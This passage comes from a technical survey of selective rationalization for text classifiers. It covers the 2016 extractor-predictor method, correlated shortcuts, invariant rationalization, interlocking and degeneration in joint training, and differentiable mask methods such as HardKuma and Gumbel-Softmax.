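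Precision also doesn't measure how much evidence the extractor missed. For smell, the extractor selects 7% of the review, and 95.1% of that selection is in the annotated sentences. Those sentences make up about 15.6% of the review, so the rationales contain roughly 43% of their words. The same calculation gives about 73% for look. Some of the missing words are filler, so the extractor may have missed less than half of the real evidence about smell.

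Finally, precision doesn't show how the predictor uses the words. A model could use arbitrary words as a code for the label and still score well if it picked them from the right sentence.

### Finding similar questions

The second task in the 2016 paper, which doesn't depend on such annotations, is to find similar questions on AskUbuntu, a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system. Many questions there repeat earlier ones. The predictor turns each question's rationale into a vector, and the program ranks 20 candidate questions by how similar their vectors are to that of the given question. Training used 167,000 questions and 16,000 pairs that users had marked as similar.

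The score is mean average precision, the mean over all queries of each ranking's average precision. Average precision is based on the share of questions down to a given rank that are truly similar, averaged over the ranks where a truly similar question appears. If the two similar questions are at ranks 1 and 4, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 75%.

| Text used | Share of words | Score on the test set |
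|---|---|---|
| Title only | 10.1% | 60.0 |
| Body only | 89.9% | 53.0 |
| Rationale, independent selection | 9.7% | 53.6 |
| Rationale, independent selection | 19.7% | 52.6 |
| Rationale, sequential selection | 11.6% | 54.6 |
| Rationale, sequential selection | 32.8% | 55.6 |

The sequential extractor does slightly better than the full body while using about a ninth of the words. This supports the view that the text it drops is mostly irrelevant. The differences are small for an evaluation with only 400 queries, and two of the four rationale models are within a point of the full body.

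The rationales compare less favorably with titles. Lei and colleagues write that the rationales reach up to 56.5, close to the titles, but that score is on the development data. On the test set, the best run they list is 4.4 points behind the titles. The extractor could also select words from the title, so a higher-scoring selection of about the same length was available to it. It often chose error messages from the body instead. These help find similar questions and rarely appear in titles, but the titles still worked better on average.

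### Why an extractor takes a correlated shortcut

The aspect ratings have an average correlation of 63.5% in the full dataset, and the high precision depends on filtering the reviews to reduce that correlation. Lei and colleagues stopped adding reviews to a training set when the correlation between its aspect ratings began to rise sharply.

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, use a small example to show why training on correlated reviews goes wrong. Take 1,000 reviews with yes-or-no labels for smell, half of them positive. Three parts of each review could serve as the rationale:

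- The sentence about smell, which is the actual reason for the label, agrees with it in 900 reviews.
- The overall verdict also agrees in 900, because people who like the smell usually like the beer.
- The sentence about palate agrees in 900 too, because it tends to go along with the other two.

Each part lets the predictor reach 90% accuracy and an average cross-entropy loss of 0.325. Training rewards the extractor only for a low loss and a short selection, so it doesn't favor the sentence about smell. If the overall verdict takes three words and the smell takes eight, the verdict's length penalty is lower by five times the penalty per word. Policy gradient will then make the extractor more likely to select the verdict, and better gradient estimates will make it do so more reliably.

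If researchers instead pick reviews where the verdict agrees with the smell label only 70% of the time, the loss for the verdict rises to 0.611, while the loss for the smell sentence stays at 0.325. This difference is much larger than any reasonable penalty for five words, so the extractor learns to select the smell sentence.

Such correlated but wrong evidence is often called a shortcut. It can faithfully show what the model used, since the predictor does rely on the verdict. But it isn't what someone wants when they ask why the beer got a good rating for smell.

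Filtering the reviews solves much of this problem, but it requires ratings for the other aspects. For example, a hospital that has only a diagnosis for each patient record could not find the less correlated records this way. The 2016 experiments used no marked rationales, but they did use labels besides the one the model was learning to predict.

### Yes-or-no labels give less guidance

Most later papers use yes-or-no labels, which make it harder to find the right words. When Yu and colleagues reimplemented the 2016 method for the look aspect and selected 10% of the words, precision was 90.1% with graded ratings and 86.1% with yes-or-no labels. They attribute the difference to the finer supervision from ratings.

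This explanation is plausible. With ratings, the extractor lowers its loss by finding the words that distinguish a four-star review from a five-star one. With yes-or-no labels, both reviews are positive, so any friendly phrase may be enough to predict the label.

Even the 90.1% is below the original 96.3%, at a somewhat lower selection rate. Bastings and colleagues came closer to the original in their reimplementation, so the result seems to depend on details of the setup. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, the 2016 method reaches only 75.0% precision for look, with yes-or-no labels and a selection rate of about 15%. That version samples the mask with a differentiable approximation instead of policy gradient, so the lower figure does not directly measure the original method.

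### Looking for evidence that holds everywhere

Chang and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts during training instead of filtering the data. They reasoned that real evidence should predict the label equally well under different conditions, which they call environments, while a shortcut should predict it better in some environments than in others.

In their example, suppose a second group of 1,000 reviews covers better-smelling beers. The sentence about smell is now favorable in 600 reviews instead of 500, and it still agrees with the label 90% of the time. There are then 580 positive labels, 540 from reviews with a favorable smell sentence and 40 from the rest. The overall verdict is favorable in 522 of these 580 reviews (90%) and in 42 of the 420 negative ones (10%). So 522 of the 564 favorable verdicts, or 92.6%, come with a positive label, compared with 90% in the first group. Only 86.7%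 of unfavorable verdicts come with a negative label. The probability of a positive label given the verdict has changed, even though its probability given the smell sentence has not.

The condition for a good rationale R is then that knowing the environment E adds nothing to it:

H(Y | R, E) = H(Y | R)

To enforce this, they train two predictors. Both read the rationale, and the second also receives the environment. If the second has a lower loss, the rationale contains evidence whose meaning depends on the environment. The extractor minimizes the first predictor's loss plus a penalty for the gap between the two:

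minimize L₁ + λ · h(L₁ − L₂)

Here h is an increasing function, such as one that returns the gap if it is positive and zero otherwise. After training, users need only the extractor and the first predictor, so they don't have to know a new text's environment.

Chang and colleagues did the opposite of the 2016 filtering by training on 10,000 reviews from the half with the most strongly correlated ratings. They split these reviews into two environments by how strong the correlation was. The extractor had to select 10, 20 or 30 consecutive words. The table gives the precision of the 2016 method and the invariant one.

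| Aspect | Words selected | 2016 method | Invariant method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look | 10 | 13.5% | 49.5% |
| Look | 20 | 13.5% | 58.0% |
| Look | 30 | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Smell | 10 | 30.3% | 48.2% |
| Smell | 20 | 34.3% | 42.7% |
| Smell | 30 | 40.0% | 44.7% |
| Palate | 10 | 28.2% | 32.8% |
| Palate | 20 | 19.8% | 44.0% |
| Palate | 30 | 19.2% | 26.5% |

For the look aspect, the 2016 method with 10 or 20 words scored below the roughly 18.5% expected from random selection. It had learned to select words from sentences other than the ones about look. This was hard to detect from prediction accuracy, because with 10 words the two methods reached 75.2% and 75.7% on the validation reviews for look.

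Correlation explains only part of the drop from 96.3% to 13.5%. Chang and colleagues also used yes-or-no labels, far fewer reviews and a fixed length, and they replaced policy gradient with an approximate gradient for the hard selection. The approximation is unlikely to be the main cause, because they also tested Yu and colleagues' extension of the 2016 method, which uses policy gradient, and its precision for look was between 12.6% and 15.8%. The extension also discourages the extractor from leaving evidence in the text it doesn't select.

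The invariant method clearly helps, especially for look, and people shown only the rationales guessed the aspect best when this method had selected them. Still, its precision is far below what Lei and colleagues got by filtering the reviews. It also needs environments in which the shortcut varies. Chang and colleagues suggest using the beer's brand, but in the experiment they built the environments from the ratings of other aspects, the same extra information that the filtering requires. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) applies this method to toxic comments, which again requires assuming that misleading features vary in predictive power between environments.

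### Using some marked rationales to find the shortcuts

Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful Explanations*, supplement the labels with human-marked rationales for a quarter of the training texts. They first train an ordinary extractor on the labels alone and run it on the marked texts. If it selects three or more consecutive words that the annotators did not mark, the method treats them as a shortcut. One example, from a negative movie review, is the phrase "received a lukewarm response on review sites", which reports other people's opinions.

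They then train the predictor to give every label the same probability when it sees only a shortcut. A second version trains another network to imitate the internal representation of shortcuts, so it can produce similar representations for unmarked texts. The predictor learns to treat these as uninformative too.

Yue and colleagues measured the overlap with human marks by the F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. Recall is the share of marked words that the extractor found. The next table compares four methods on five tasks. The last column gives the better of the two shortcut versions, before the researchers added altered copies of the training texts.

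| Task | Labels only | Labels only, invariant | A quarter marked | A quarter marked, shortcuts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 28.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 | 34.6 |
| Multi-sentence reading questions | 23.9 | 30.4 | 55.4 | 57.0 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 19.7 | 20.8 | 43.0 | 47.6 |
| Medical trial results | 8.9 | 9.0 | 25.1 | 31.3 |
| Fact checking | 25.4 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 47.0 |

Removing shortcuts improves every row by 1.6 to 6.3 points, but adding the marks helps much more on the two reading tasks and the medical task. The invariant method makes a large difference only for fact checking and a moderate one for the first reading task.

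The method also relies on annotators marking all the evidence. Zaidan and colleagues found that annotators often mark different phrases in the same review, so some of the supposed shortcuts are probably good evidence that one annotator skipped. Teaching the predictor to ignore them should raise the F1 score, which measures agreement with that annotator, even when it removes useful information.

### Correlations that the extractor creates

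All these methods assume that the shortcut is already in the data. Liu and colleagues argue that an extractor can create a new one even in clean data. For example, positive and negative beer reviews both contain full stops, so a full stop doesn't indicate the label. But suppose the extractor happens to select full stops more often from positive reviews. Among the snippets the predictor receives, a full stop then indicates a positive label. Once the predictor learns this, selecting full stops from positive reviews lowers the loss, so the extractor does it more.

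In symbols, a pattern T can be independent of the label in the dataset and still depend on it after selection by an extractor g:

P(Y | T) = P(Y), but P(Y | T, g) ≠ P(Y)

Earlier work treated the selected snippets as if they were a fair sample of the text. If this feedback goes unchecked, it leads to degeneration.

Liu and colleagues trained an extractor only to select about 10% of the words, without rewarding it for good predictions, and then trained a predictor on these essentially random snippets. For aroma, this predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, close to that of a predictor given the full text. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same snippets. They conclude that the snippets contain little real sentiment and that the first predictor learned meaningless patterns.

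The experiment shows that high training accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the rationales, but it is weaker evidence for their particular mechanism. Nothing systematically leads an extractor that receives no feedback from the labels to select different patterns from positive and negative reviews. The predictor may have memorized the training snippets, which would also explain why it did much worse on validation data. The 58% may also underestimate the information in the snippets, because the predictor trained on full reviews had never seen such fragments. In Yu and colleagues' experiments on look, a classifier trained on a random 10% of the words reached 65.7%.

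Their remedy is a third network, the attacker, which selects words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats full stops as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select full stops from negative reviews. Training then pushes the predictor's output for these selections toward 50%, so full stops are no longer a useful signal.

The attacker could also select real praise from a negative review, which would train the predictor to discount real evidence. Liu and colleagues show that this damage is limited if praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. The predictor is trained to output a 100% probability of positive for praise the extractor selects from positive reviews, and 50% for praise the attacker selects from negative ones. The average target is therefore at least 75%, so the predictor still treats praise as positive.

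With the 2016 architecture, this training raised the F1 score by 0.9 to 9.0 points in all nine beer settings. The largest gain, from 48.8 to 57.8, was for the look aspect at a selection rate of 10%. But all these text results come from a single random seed, which fixes the random choices in training. *Breaking Free from MMI*, by much the same group, compares the two methods over five seeds at a selection rate of about 15%. The gains there are 0.6 and 1.8 points on beer reviews and 0.3 and 0.9 on hotel reviews, mostly smaller than the variation between seeds. The attack idea may help at some selection rates, but the improvement is less certain than the first results suggest.

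### Is predicting the label the right goal?

*Breaking Free from MMI* criticizes the maximum mutual information criterion for a different reason: it gives the extractor little incentive to complete a rationale that is already good enough. Take the review "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much". Either half is enough to predict a positive label, so once the extractor has selected one half, adding the other hardly lowers the loss. If R₁ and R₂ are two such parts, then in these cases

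I(Y; R₂ | R₁) ≤ I(Y; R₂)

where I is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the label. The second part is less informative once the first is known. The sigmoid at the predictor's output makes this worse because it flattens out near 0 and 1, which makes the gradient small.

The researchers took human-marked rationales from the aroma reviews and replaced some of their words with random words from the rest of the review. As the share of human-marked words rose, the loss fell quickly at first, then much more slowly above about 60%.

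They therefore trained the extractor on a different quantity, the norm of the predictor's internal representation of the rationale, meaning the length of that vector. A trained network responds strongly to inputs that match directions its weights have learned, and turns unfamiliar inputs into vectors close to zero. In the replacement experiment, the norm kept growing as more genuine words came in, and it grew faster toward the end. The extractor's new objective is

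minimize −log ‖Enc(R)‖

where Enc(R) is the predictor's final-layer representation of the rationale. The predictor still learns from the labels as before. The researchers also tried adding the two extractor objectives together, since the usual loss gives more guidance early in training and the norm gives more later.

| Task | Usual objective | Norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, look | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
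| Beer, aroma | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel, service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

These F1 scores are averages over five seeds. The improvement for look is clear. For aroma, the norm's 2.9-point advantage could be due to chance, because scores under the usual objective had a standard deviation of 10.4 points between seeds. With both networks based on BERT, a larger pretrained language model, the reported F1 score for look rises from 25.2 to 49.9, but the lower figure comes from another paper's experiments.

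How serious the original problem is depends on what the rationale is for. Stopping after "The food is very delicious" is fine if the rationale only has to be sufficient for the prediction, but the missing half matters if a reader wants all the evidence. Also, because the beer annotations cover whole sentences, some of the last 40% of the marked words are filler that adds little to any prediction.

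The new objective also has no obvious protection against correlated shortcuts. If the predictor has learned to infer a good smell from a good overall verdict, its representation of the verdict should also have a large norm. The reported gains show that the extractor recovers more of the marked text, but the experiments did not include the strongly correlated reviews on which Chang and colleagues saw the 2016 method fail.

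### Do rationales make a classifier more robust?

A predictor that reads only a rationale should be unaffected by misleading text in the input if the extractor leaves that text out. Liu and colleagues mention this as a possible benefit of training on rationales and cite *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* by Chen, He, Narasimhan and Chen (2022).

Chang and colleagues tested a simple case by adding punctuation to the start of movie reviews. In the training data, a comma went with positive reviews and a full stop with negative ones. This held in 90% of cases in one environment and 70% in the other. They reversed the pattern in the test data, where it held in only 10% or 30% of cases.

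The 2016 method included the added punctuation in its rationale for 78.2% of the test reviews, and its accuracy was 72.3%. The invariant method never selected the punctuation and reached 87.1% accuracy. A predictor that used only the punctuation would have been right about 20% of the time, so the 2016 method had also learned from the reviews themselves. But extracting rationales did not stop it from relying on added text that had predicted the label during training.

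Yue and colleagues tested their models on other collections of movie reviews. The extractor trained on labels alone scored 85.3 on IMDB, which contains reviews by ordinary viewers, but only 45.3 on SST-2, which contains short remarks by professional critics. A model that had learned from marked rationales for a quarter of its training texts scored 89.5 on IMDB and 75.9 on SST-2. Yue and colleagues attribute the poor result to shortcuts that don't work on the new texts. Length may also contribute, because an extractor trained to select about a tenth of a long review may give the predictor only a word or two from a short one.

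## Why is joint training unstable?

Joint training is unstable mainly because the extractor and the predictor learn from each other's output while both are still poor. It is also unstable because the extractor's reward is noisy, the penalties can drive it to select all or none of the text, and the masks it samples during training differ from those it uses at test time. Several remedies help, but *Learn from A Rationalist* still reports large losses of accuracy for small models.

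### One reward for the whole mask

A review of n words has 2ⁿ possible masks, and each mask tried gives only a single loss, so every word's update contains noise from all the other words. As a simplified case, suppose a review has 145 words, the extractor selects each with a probability of 0.5, and selecting any word raises or lowers the loss by the same amount, whatever else is in the mask. Even with the best constant baseline, a single mask's estimate for one word is the true gradient plus 144 random terms, one for each other word. Each term is as large as the true gradient and equally likely to be positive or negative, so the typical error is √144, or 12, times the true gradient. Reducing the error to the size of the gradient would take 144 masks per review.

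The gradient is easier to estimate for real reviews because few words affect the cost. If only six do, the typical error for each of them is √5 (about 2.2) times its true gradient. But the other 139 words get random updates slightly larger than that error, although their true gradient is zero.

Averaging over thousands of reviews removes much of this noise, though Jain and colleagues found that results could still vary considerably with the random seed. Even an exact gradient can lead training to the wrong rationale.

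### Interlocking

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes how the two networks can keep each other stuck at a poor solution. If the extractor selects poor phrases early in training, the predictor learns to use only those, and its loss may be higher on a better phrase that it wasn't trained on. The extractor is then rewarded for continuing to select the poor phrases.

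Suppose the label is whether a beer smells good, and half of the labels are positive. The sentence about smell agrees with the label in 90% of reviews, and the overall verdict agrees in 80%. The extractor happens to start by selecting the verdict almost every time, so the predictor learns to predict the label from verdicts but learns nothing about smell sentences. When it receives a smell sentence, it gives each label a probability of 50%. The table shows the average cross-entropy loss for each combination.

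| Selected phrase | Predictor trained on verdicts | Predictor trained on smell sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Smell sentence | 0.693 | 0.325 |

The smell sentence is the better rationale, with a loss of 0.325 once the predictor has learned to use it. But with the predictor trained on verdicts, switching to the smell sentence raises the loss from 0.500 to 0.693, so policy gradient makes the smell sentence even less probable. Neither network can lower the loss by changing alone, so the two are at a Nash equilibrium.

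The same numbers show what the extractor's objective looks like. Let π be the probability of selecting the smell sentence. For each of the two predictors, the expected loss is a straight line in π:

trained on verdicts: 0.693π + 0.500(1 − π)

trained on smell sentences: 0.325π + 0.693(1 − π)

If training always reaches the better of these two predictors, the loss follows the lower line. It starts at 0.500, rises to about 0.57 at π = 0.34, and then falls to 0.325. An extractor that starts with π below 0.34 moves toward the verdict.

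The 2021 analysis proves that the objective has this general shape. Write L*(π) for the loss of an extractor with selection probabilities π, given the best predictor for that extractor. For any two extractors and any β between 0 and 1,

L*(βπ₁ + (1 − β)π₂) ≥ βL*(π₁) + (1 − β)L*(π₂)

The inequality holds because one predictor has to handle both kinds of selections on the left, while each extractor on the right has its own predictor. A function that satisfies this inequality is concave, so it can have a local minimum at each end of its domain, and gradient descent may settle at the worse one.

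The theorem allows such traps but doesn't show that they occur, because a straight line is also concave. A flexible predictor could learn to use verdicts as well as smell sentences, since the words show which one it has received. The loss would then fall in a straight line from 0.500 to 0.325, and the extractor would get stuck only if it stopped selecting the smell sentence before the predictor had been trained on enough examples of it.

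The researchers therefore tested whether training gets stuck in practice. They had the extractor select one sentence per review, and first trained the predictor only on opening sentences. These usually describe the beer's look and contain the marked evidence about aroma in only 0.5% of the test reviews. After 20 passes over the opening sentences, followed by normal joint training, the 2016 method still selected the opening sentence in 80.5% of reviews. Increasing the number of passes from 10 to 20 lowered its F1 score for aroma from 61.5 to 11.0, while accuracy fell much less, from 82.6% to 76.8%.

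In another test, they added punctuation to the start of each review, and this punctuation agreed with the aroma label 80% of the time. The real evidence allowed higher accuracy, so the training objective favored it. Yet the 2016 method selected the opening sentence in 99.9% of reviews. Training failed to reach a better solution that was available, which is a different problem from a shortcut that predicts the label as well as the real evidence does.

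These experiments deliberately pushed training toward the wrong sentence, and the effect was milder with an ordinary start. For aroma and palate, the 2016 method selected the overall verdict in more than 20% of reviews during the first seven passes, but it ended with F1 scores of 65.9 and 51.0. The researchers saw no severe interlocking for the look aspect.

### All of the text or none of it

Jain and colleagues found that the 2016 method often selected the whole text or none of it. They tried 20 settings of the penalty weights for each task, and in many cases the selection rate never settled near the target. The differentiable successor by Bastings and colleagues collapsed in the same way.

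The penalties suggest how this can happen. Jain and colleagues charged λ₂ times the share of neighboring word pairs where the mask switches, and selecting everything or nothing causes no switches. If the extractor selects each word independently with probability p, the expected penalty for switches is

λ₂ · 2p(1 − p)

The penalty is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. With λ₂ = 2, the highest value tried, it reaches 1.0. On a task with two equally common labels, a predictor that has learned nothing has a loss of only 0.693. Early in training, the penalty can therefore outweigh anything the extractor could gain from better predictions. It pushes probabilities below 0.5 down and those above 0.5 up.

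The length penalty, which here applies only above a limit, may be too weak to stop the extractor from selecting the whole text. With a limit of 20% and λ₁ = 0.01, the lowest value searched, selecting everything adds only 0.008 to the loss. At the other extreme, the extractor selects nothing, and the predictor learns only how common each label is. Selecting an occasional word then doesn't improve the prediction, so the extractor isn't rewarded for selecting more.

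Once the probability p of selecting a word is close to 0 or 1, training has difficulty changing it, because the gradient for the word's logit contains the factor p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.01, about 25 times smaller.

Poorly chosen penalty weights can't fully explain the instability, because Bastings and colleagues' method adjusts its penalty automatically. The networks may also have contributed. Jain and colleagues used BERT models, training only the top two layers, and suspect that replacing unselected words with zeros disturbs such models.

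Collapse now seems the easiest of these problems to prevent. *Learn from A Rationalist* penalizes the squared difference between the number of selected words and a target number, so selecting too few words is penalized as much as selecting too many. With a target of about 10% on movie reviews, the average selection rates were between 9.7% and 10.3%. However, a correct length doesn't mean that the extractor found the right words.

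### Sampled masks and most probable masks

The program samples masks only during training. At test time, it usually selects only the words with a selection probability above 0.5. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* points out that almost no word reaches this threshold during the first few passes over the data.

Suppose the extractor selects each word in a 145-word review with probability 0.3. The predictor then receives about 44 words per sampled mask in training but none at test time, when only words with probabilities above 0.5 are kept. If the probabilities of the six best words rise to 0.49, the extractor has learned a lot, but the test rationale is still empty.

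This interferes with early stopping, the practice of ending training when the score on held-out data stops improving. The held-out score can't improve while all the rationales are empty. The predictor may already be overfitting to the sampled snippets during this time, but the score doesn't show it.

One way to avoid the threshold is to select a fixed share of the words, taking those with the highest probabilities. The held-out score can then improve as soon as the right words move up the ranking, even if their probabilities are still below 0.5.

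### Training the predictor first

Since interlocking starts with a predictor that knows only poor selections, one remedy is to train the predictor on complete texts before the extractor begins. For the AskUbuntu task, *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* used three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the full text.
2. Keep this classifier fixed as the predictor, and train the extractor.
3. Train all the networks together.

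In the beer example, a predictor trained this way has already processed smell sentences, so it can reward the extractor for selecting them. It also gives the extractor a stable target during the second step.

Yu and colleagues say that the three steps made training much more stable and improved the results, but they give no figures for the gain. Even with these steps, the 2016 method's mean average precision was much lower with 20% of the words (43.6) than with the full question body (51.6). A predictor trained on the other 80% scored 47.8, so the extractor had missed a lot of useful text.

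Early stopping was part of the difficulty because the best held-out score often came after only a few passes of the third step, when the extractor may not have finished learning. A predictor trained on full texts has not been trained on fragments, so its initial rewards may also be misleading.

### A helper that reads the whole text

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* proposes a remedy called A2R (attention-to-rationale), which adds a second predictor during training. The extractor gives every sentence in the review an attention weight. The second predictor receives the whole review with these weights, and the ordinary predictor receives only the sentences with the highest weights.

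The extractor minimizes

Lₐ + λ · JS

where Lₐ is the helper's prediction loss and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two predictors' outputs differ. The ordinary predictor minimizes its own loss plus the same divergence term. No gradient passes from it to the extractor, so A2R avoids the noise of policy gradient as well.

In the beer example, a smell sentence with a weight of only 0.1 still affects the helper's prediction in every review. The helper can therefore learn what the sentence means, and its gradient can push the extractor towards a higher weight, which would lower the loss. Under certain assumptions, the helper's objective is convex, so it has no separate local minimum at the worse end.

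But the helper does best when it can use several sentences at once, and it may put the most weight on the wrong one. The divergence term counters this by favoring weights that let the ordinary predictor reach the same answer from the selected text alone. After training, the program discards the helper, so the final prediction depends only on the rationale.

The next table shows F1 scores after the researchers had first trained the predictor on opening sentences.

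| Aspect | Passes over opening sentences | 2016 method | A2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma | 10 | 61.5 | 69.2 |
| Aroma | 15 | 49.3 | 51.7 |
| Aroma | 20 | 11.0 | 46.3 |
| Palate | 10 | 5.5 | 45.5 |
| Palate | 15 | 1.3 | 27.7 |
| Palate | 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A2R often escapes a bad start where the 2016 method doesn't, but it fails completely in the last row. The researchers repeated that experiment with λ = 0, which trains the extractor on soft attention alone. The theory predicts that this version won't get stuck, yet it selected the opening sentence in 97.3% of reviews. They suspect that the predictor had become so confident that its gradients almost vanished. If so, removing the concavity isn't enough to guarantee an escape.

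With ordinary training, A2R raised the F1 score from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate. The score hardly changed for look, where there was little interlocking to remove. It rose from 24.1 to 34.9 on movie reviews.

*Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) objects that A2R isn't guaranteed to escape interlocking and that λ has to be tuned. The failure on palate supports the first objection. The second seems less serious, because A2R worked reasonably well for values of λ between 0.1 and 2.

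### Sharing an encoder or changing the learning speed

*FR* (2022) introduced folded rationalization, in which the extractor and the predictor share an encoder, the part of the network that turns words into contextual vectors. Because the extractor needs this encoder to process full reviews, the predictor can't adapt it entirely to the snippets it receives.

A test of this on palate started from extractors deliberately skewed to cause degeneration. With the mildest skew, the F1 score was 43.9 for the 2016 method and 59.6 with the shared encoder. With the strongest, the scores were 8.8 and 51.0. In that last case the 2016 method had the higher accuracy, 87.6% against 84.8%, although its rationales barely overlapped with the marked evidence.

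This improvement is large, but it was measured under artificial conditions and relates more directly to degeneration than to interlocking. The supporting theory assumes that the models fit the data perfectly. The design applies only to the basic two-part architecture, without additional networks such as A2R's helper.

A simpler change is to let the two networks learn at different speeds, which Liu and colleagues list among the remedies from 2023. Slowing the predictor can give it less time to overfit to the first selections, while slowing the extractor can keep it trying different phrases for longer. Slowing the extractor does not always work, because the 2021 interlocking experiments used a tenth of the default learning rate for policy gradient and the 2016 method still got stuck.

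Training several extractors with one predictor could also help. If the extractors start with different selections, the predictor is trained on more of the text and is less likely to learn from only one poor kind of snippet. The benefit would disappear if all the extractors soon converged on the same phrase.

### What recent work still reports

None of these remedies has fully solved the problem. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024) argue in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* that earlier methods only reduce interlocking, and their own method does not use joint training. Liu and colleagues also note that some proposed fixes can't rule out degeneration.

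*Learn from A Rationalist* provides the clearest recent measurements, comparing models that use the full input with jointly trained models that can use only a small part of it. The table gives average accuracy over ten random seeds. In the image task, CIFAR-10, the model classifies images into ten kinds of objects, and the extractor selects small square patches instead of words.

| Task | Network | Full input | Rationale only |
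|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, about 10% selected | BERT Base | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| Movie reviews, about 10% selected | BERT Small | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| Movie reviews, about 10% selected | BERT Mini | 87.7% | 86.3% |
| Images, about 15% selected | ViT Base | 98.4% | 96.4% |
| Images, about 15% selected | ViT Small | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Images, about 15% selected | ViT Tiny | 96.8% | 79.7% |

The losses on text are small, even for the smallest network. On images, they grow from 2 points for the largest network to 17 for the smallest. The researchers attribute this to the circular training, which is harder when neither network is good enough to guide the other.

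Limiting the selection to 15% of the image also removes information, but that explains only a small part of the loss. When the smallest image network also learned from a larger model's selections and predictions, it reached 93.6% with the same share of the image. So good selections existed and the network could use them, but joint training alone had not found them. These models used a differentiable approximation instead of policy gradient, so replacing reinforcement learning is not enough to make joint training reliable.

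## Can the extractor be trained without reinforcement learning?

Yes, and most recent systems are. Some make the selection step differentiable, so that backpropagation can reach the extractor through the mask. Others train the extractor on something other than the predictor's loss, such as the importance scores of an already trained classifier or the selections of a larger extractor. Both approaches usually give steadier results than policy gradient, though the differentiable methods either change the problem slightly or use an inexact gradient.

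### HardKuma

To let gradients through the mask, Bastings and colleagues also allow values between 0 and 1. A word with a value of 0.4 reaches the predictor with its vector multiplied by 0.4. They draw the values from a distribution they call HardKuma, which often returns exactly 0 or 1, so the extractor can still drop a word completely.

For each word, the extractor outputs two positive numbers, a and b, instead of a single probability. The program then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and turns it into a mask value h:

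k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = l + (r − l) · k

h = min(1, max(0, t))

The first line draws k from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the range between 0 and 1 and can concentrate near both ends. The second stretches that range to between l and r, for example −0.1 and 1.1. The third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With a = b = 0.5, the draws u = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give t = −0.057, 0.575 and 1.076, so the mask values are 0, 0.575 and 1.

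The probabilities of the two exact values have simple formulas. The chance that k is at most x is F(x) = 1 − (1 − xᵃ)ᵇ, and therefore

P(h = 0) = F(−l / (r − l))

P(h = 1) = 1 − F((1 − l) / (r − l))

In the example, the program drops the word with probability 15.7%, keeps it whole with probability 20.6%, and otherwise gives it a fractional value. Training changes a and b to shift these probabilities.

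Once the program has drawn u, it computes h from u, a and b by ordinary arithmetic. A fractional h changes smoothly with a and b, so backpropagation can compute its derivative. A clipped h contributes no gradient from the prediction loss, but the same word may get a fractional value in the next draw. This technique, called reparameterization, also makes credit assignment easier, because each word with a fractional value gets its own derivative, whereas policy gradient has only one loss value for the whole mask.

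### Setting the selection rate in advance

The formula for P(h = 0) also gives the expected number of selected words without any sampling:

E[length] = Σ (1 − P(hᵢ = 0))

The expected number of switches between selected and unselected words has a similar formula. Both are smooth functions of the extractor's parameters, so training can lower them by plain gradient descent.

Bastings and colleagues used this to aim for a chosen selection rate. Instead of finding the length penalty's weight λ by trial and error, they let the program learn it:

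max over λ, min over both networks: prediction loss + λ · (expected selection rate − target rate)

This is a Lagrangian relaxation, a standard way to turn a constraint into a penalty. While the extractor selects too much, the program raises λ, which increases the penalty for each extra word. When the selection rate falls below the target, the program lowers λ. With the original yes-or-no masks, training by this method became unstable and sometimes ended with every word selected.

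On the beer reviews, they compared HardKuma's precision with that of their own reimplementation of the 2016 method at equal selection rates.

| Aspect | Selection rate | 2016 method, reimplemented | HardKuma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look | 13% | 94.8% | 98.1% |
| Smell | 7% | 95.1% | 96.8% |
| Palate | 7% | 80.5% | 89.8% |

The improvement for palate is large, but the one for smell is small enough that it could be due to chance, since the paper reports no spread across random seeds. HardKuma also did better on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains sentences from movie reviews, here labeled with five classes from very negative to very positive. With about 40% of the words, it reached 45.8% accuracy, compared with 42.2% for policy gradient and 47.4% for a classifier given the full sentence.

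One drawback is that the trained model can still use fractional values. At test time, it checks whether 0, 1 or a value in between is most likely for each word, and if it is a value in between, the model uses an average. A list of highlighted words doesn't show that some of them were scaled down before they reached the predictor.

### Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax

Another approach, straight-through Gumbel-Softmax, keeps the mask strictly binary when the predictor reads the text but treats it as continuous when computing the gradient. *Learn from A Rationalist* uses this approach and describes Gumbel-Softmax as a standard component of rationale extraction.

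The extractor outputs two scores for each word, Z₀ for leaving it out and Z₁ for selecting it. The program adds random noise, G₀ and G₁, from the Gumbel distribution and computes a soft selection value:

S = exp((Z₁ + G₁)/τ) / (exp((Z₀ + G₀)/τ) + exp((Z₁ + G₁)/τ))

It selects the word if S is above 0.5, which happens when Z₁ + G₁ is larger than Z₀ + G₀. With Gumbel noise, the probability of this is exactly σ(Z₁ − Z₀). The masks therefore follow the same distribution as those of a 2016 extractor whose logit is Z₁ − Z₀, and only the gradient differs. Backpropagation treats the binary mask value M as if it were S:

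∂M/∂S ≈ 1

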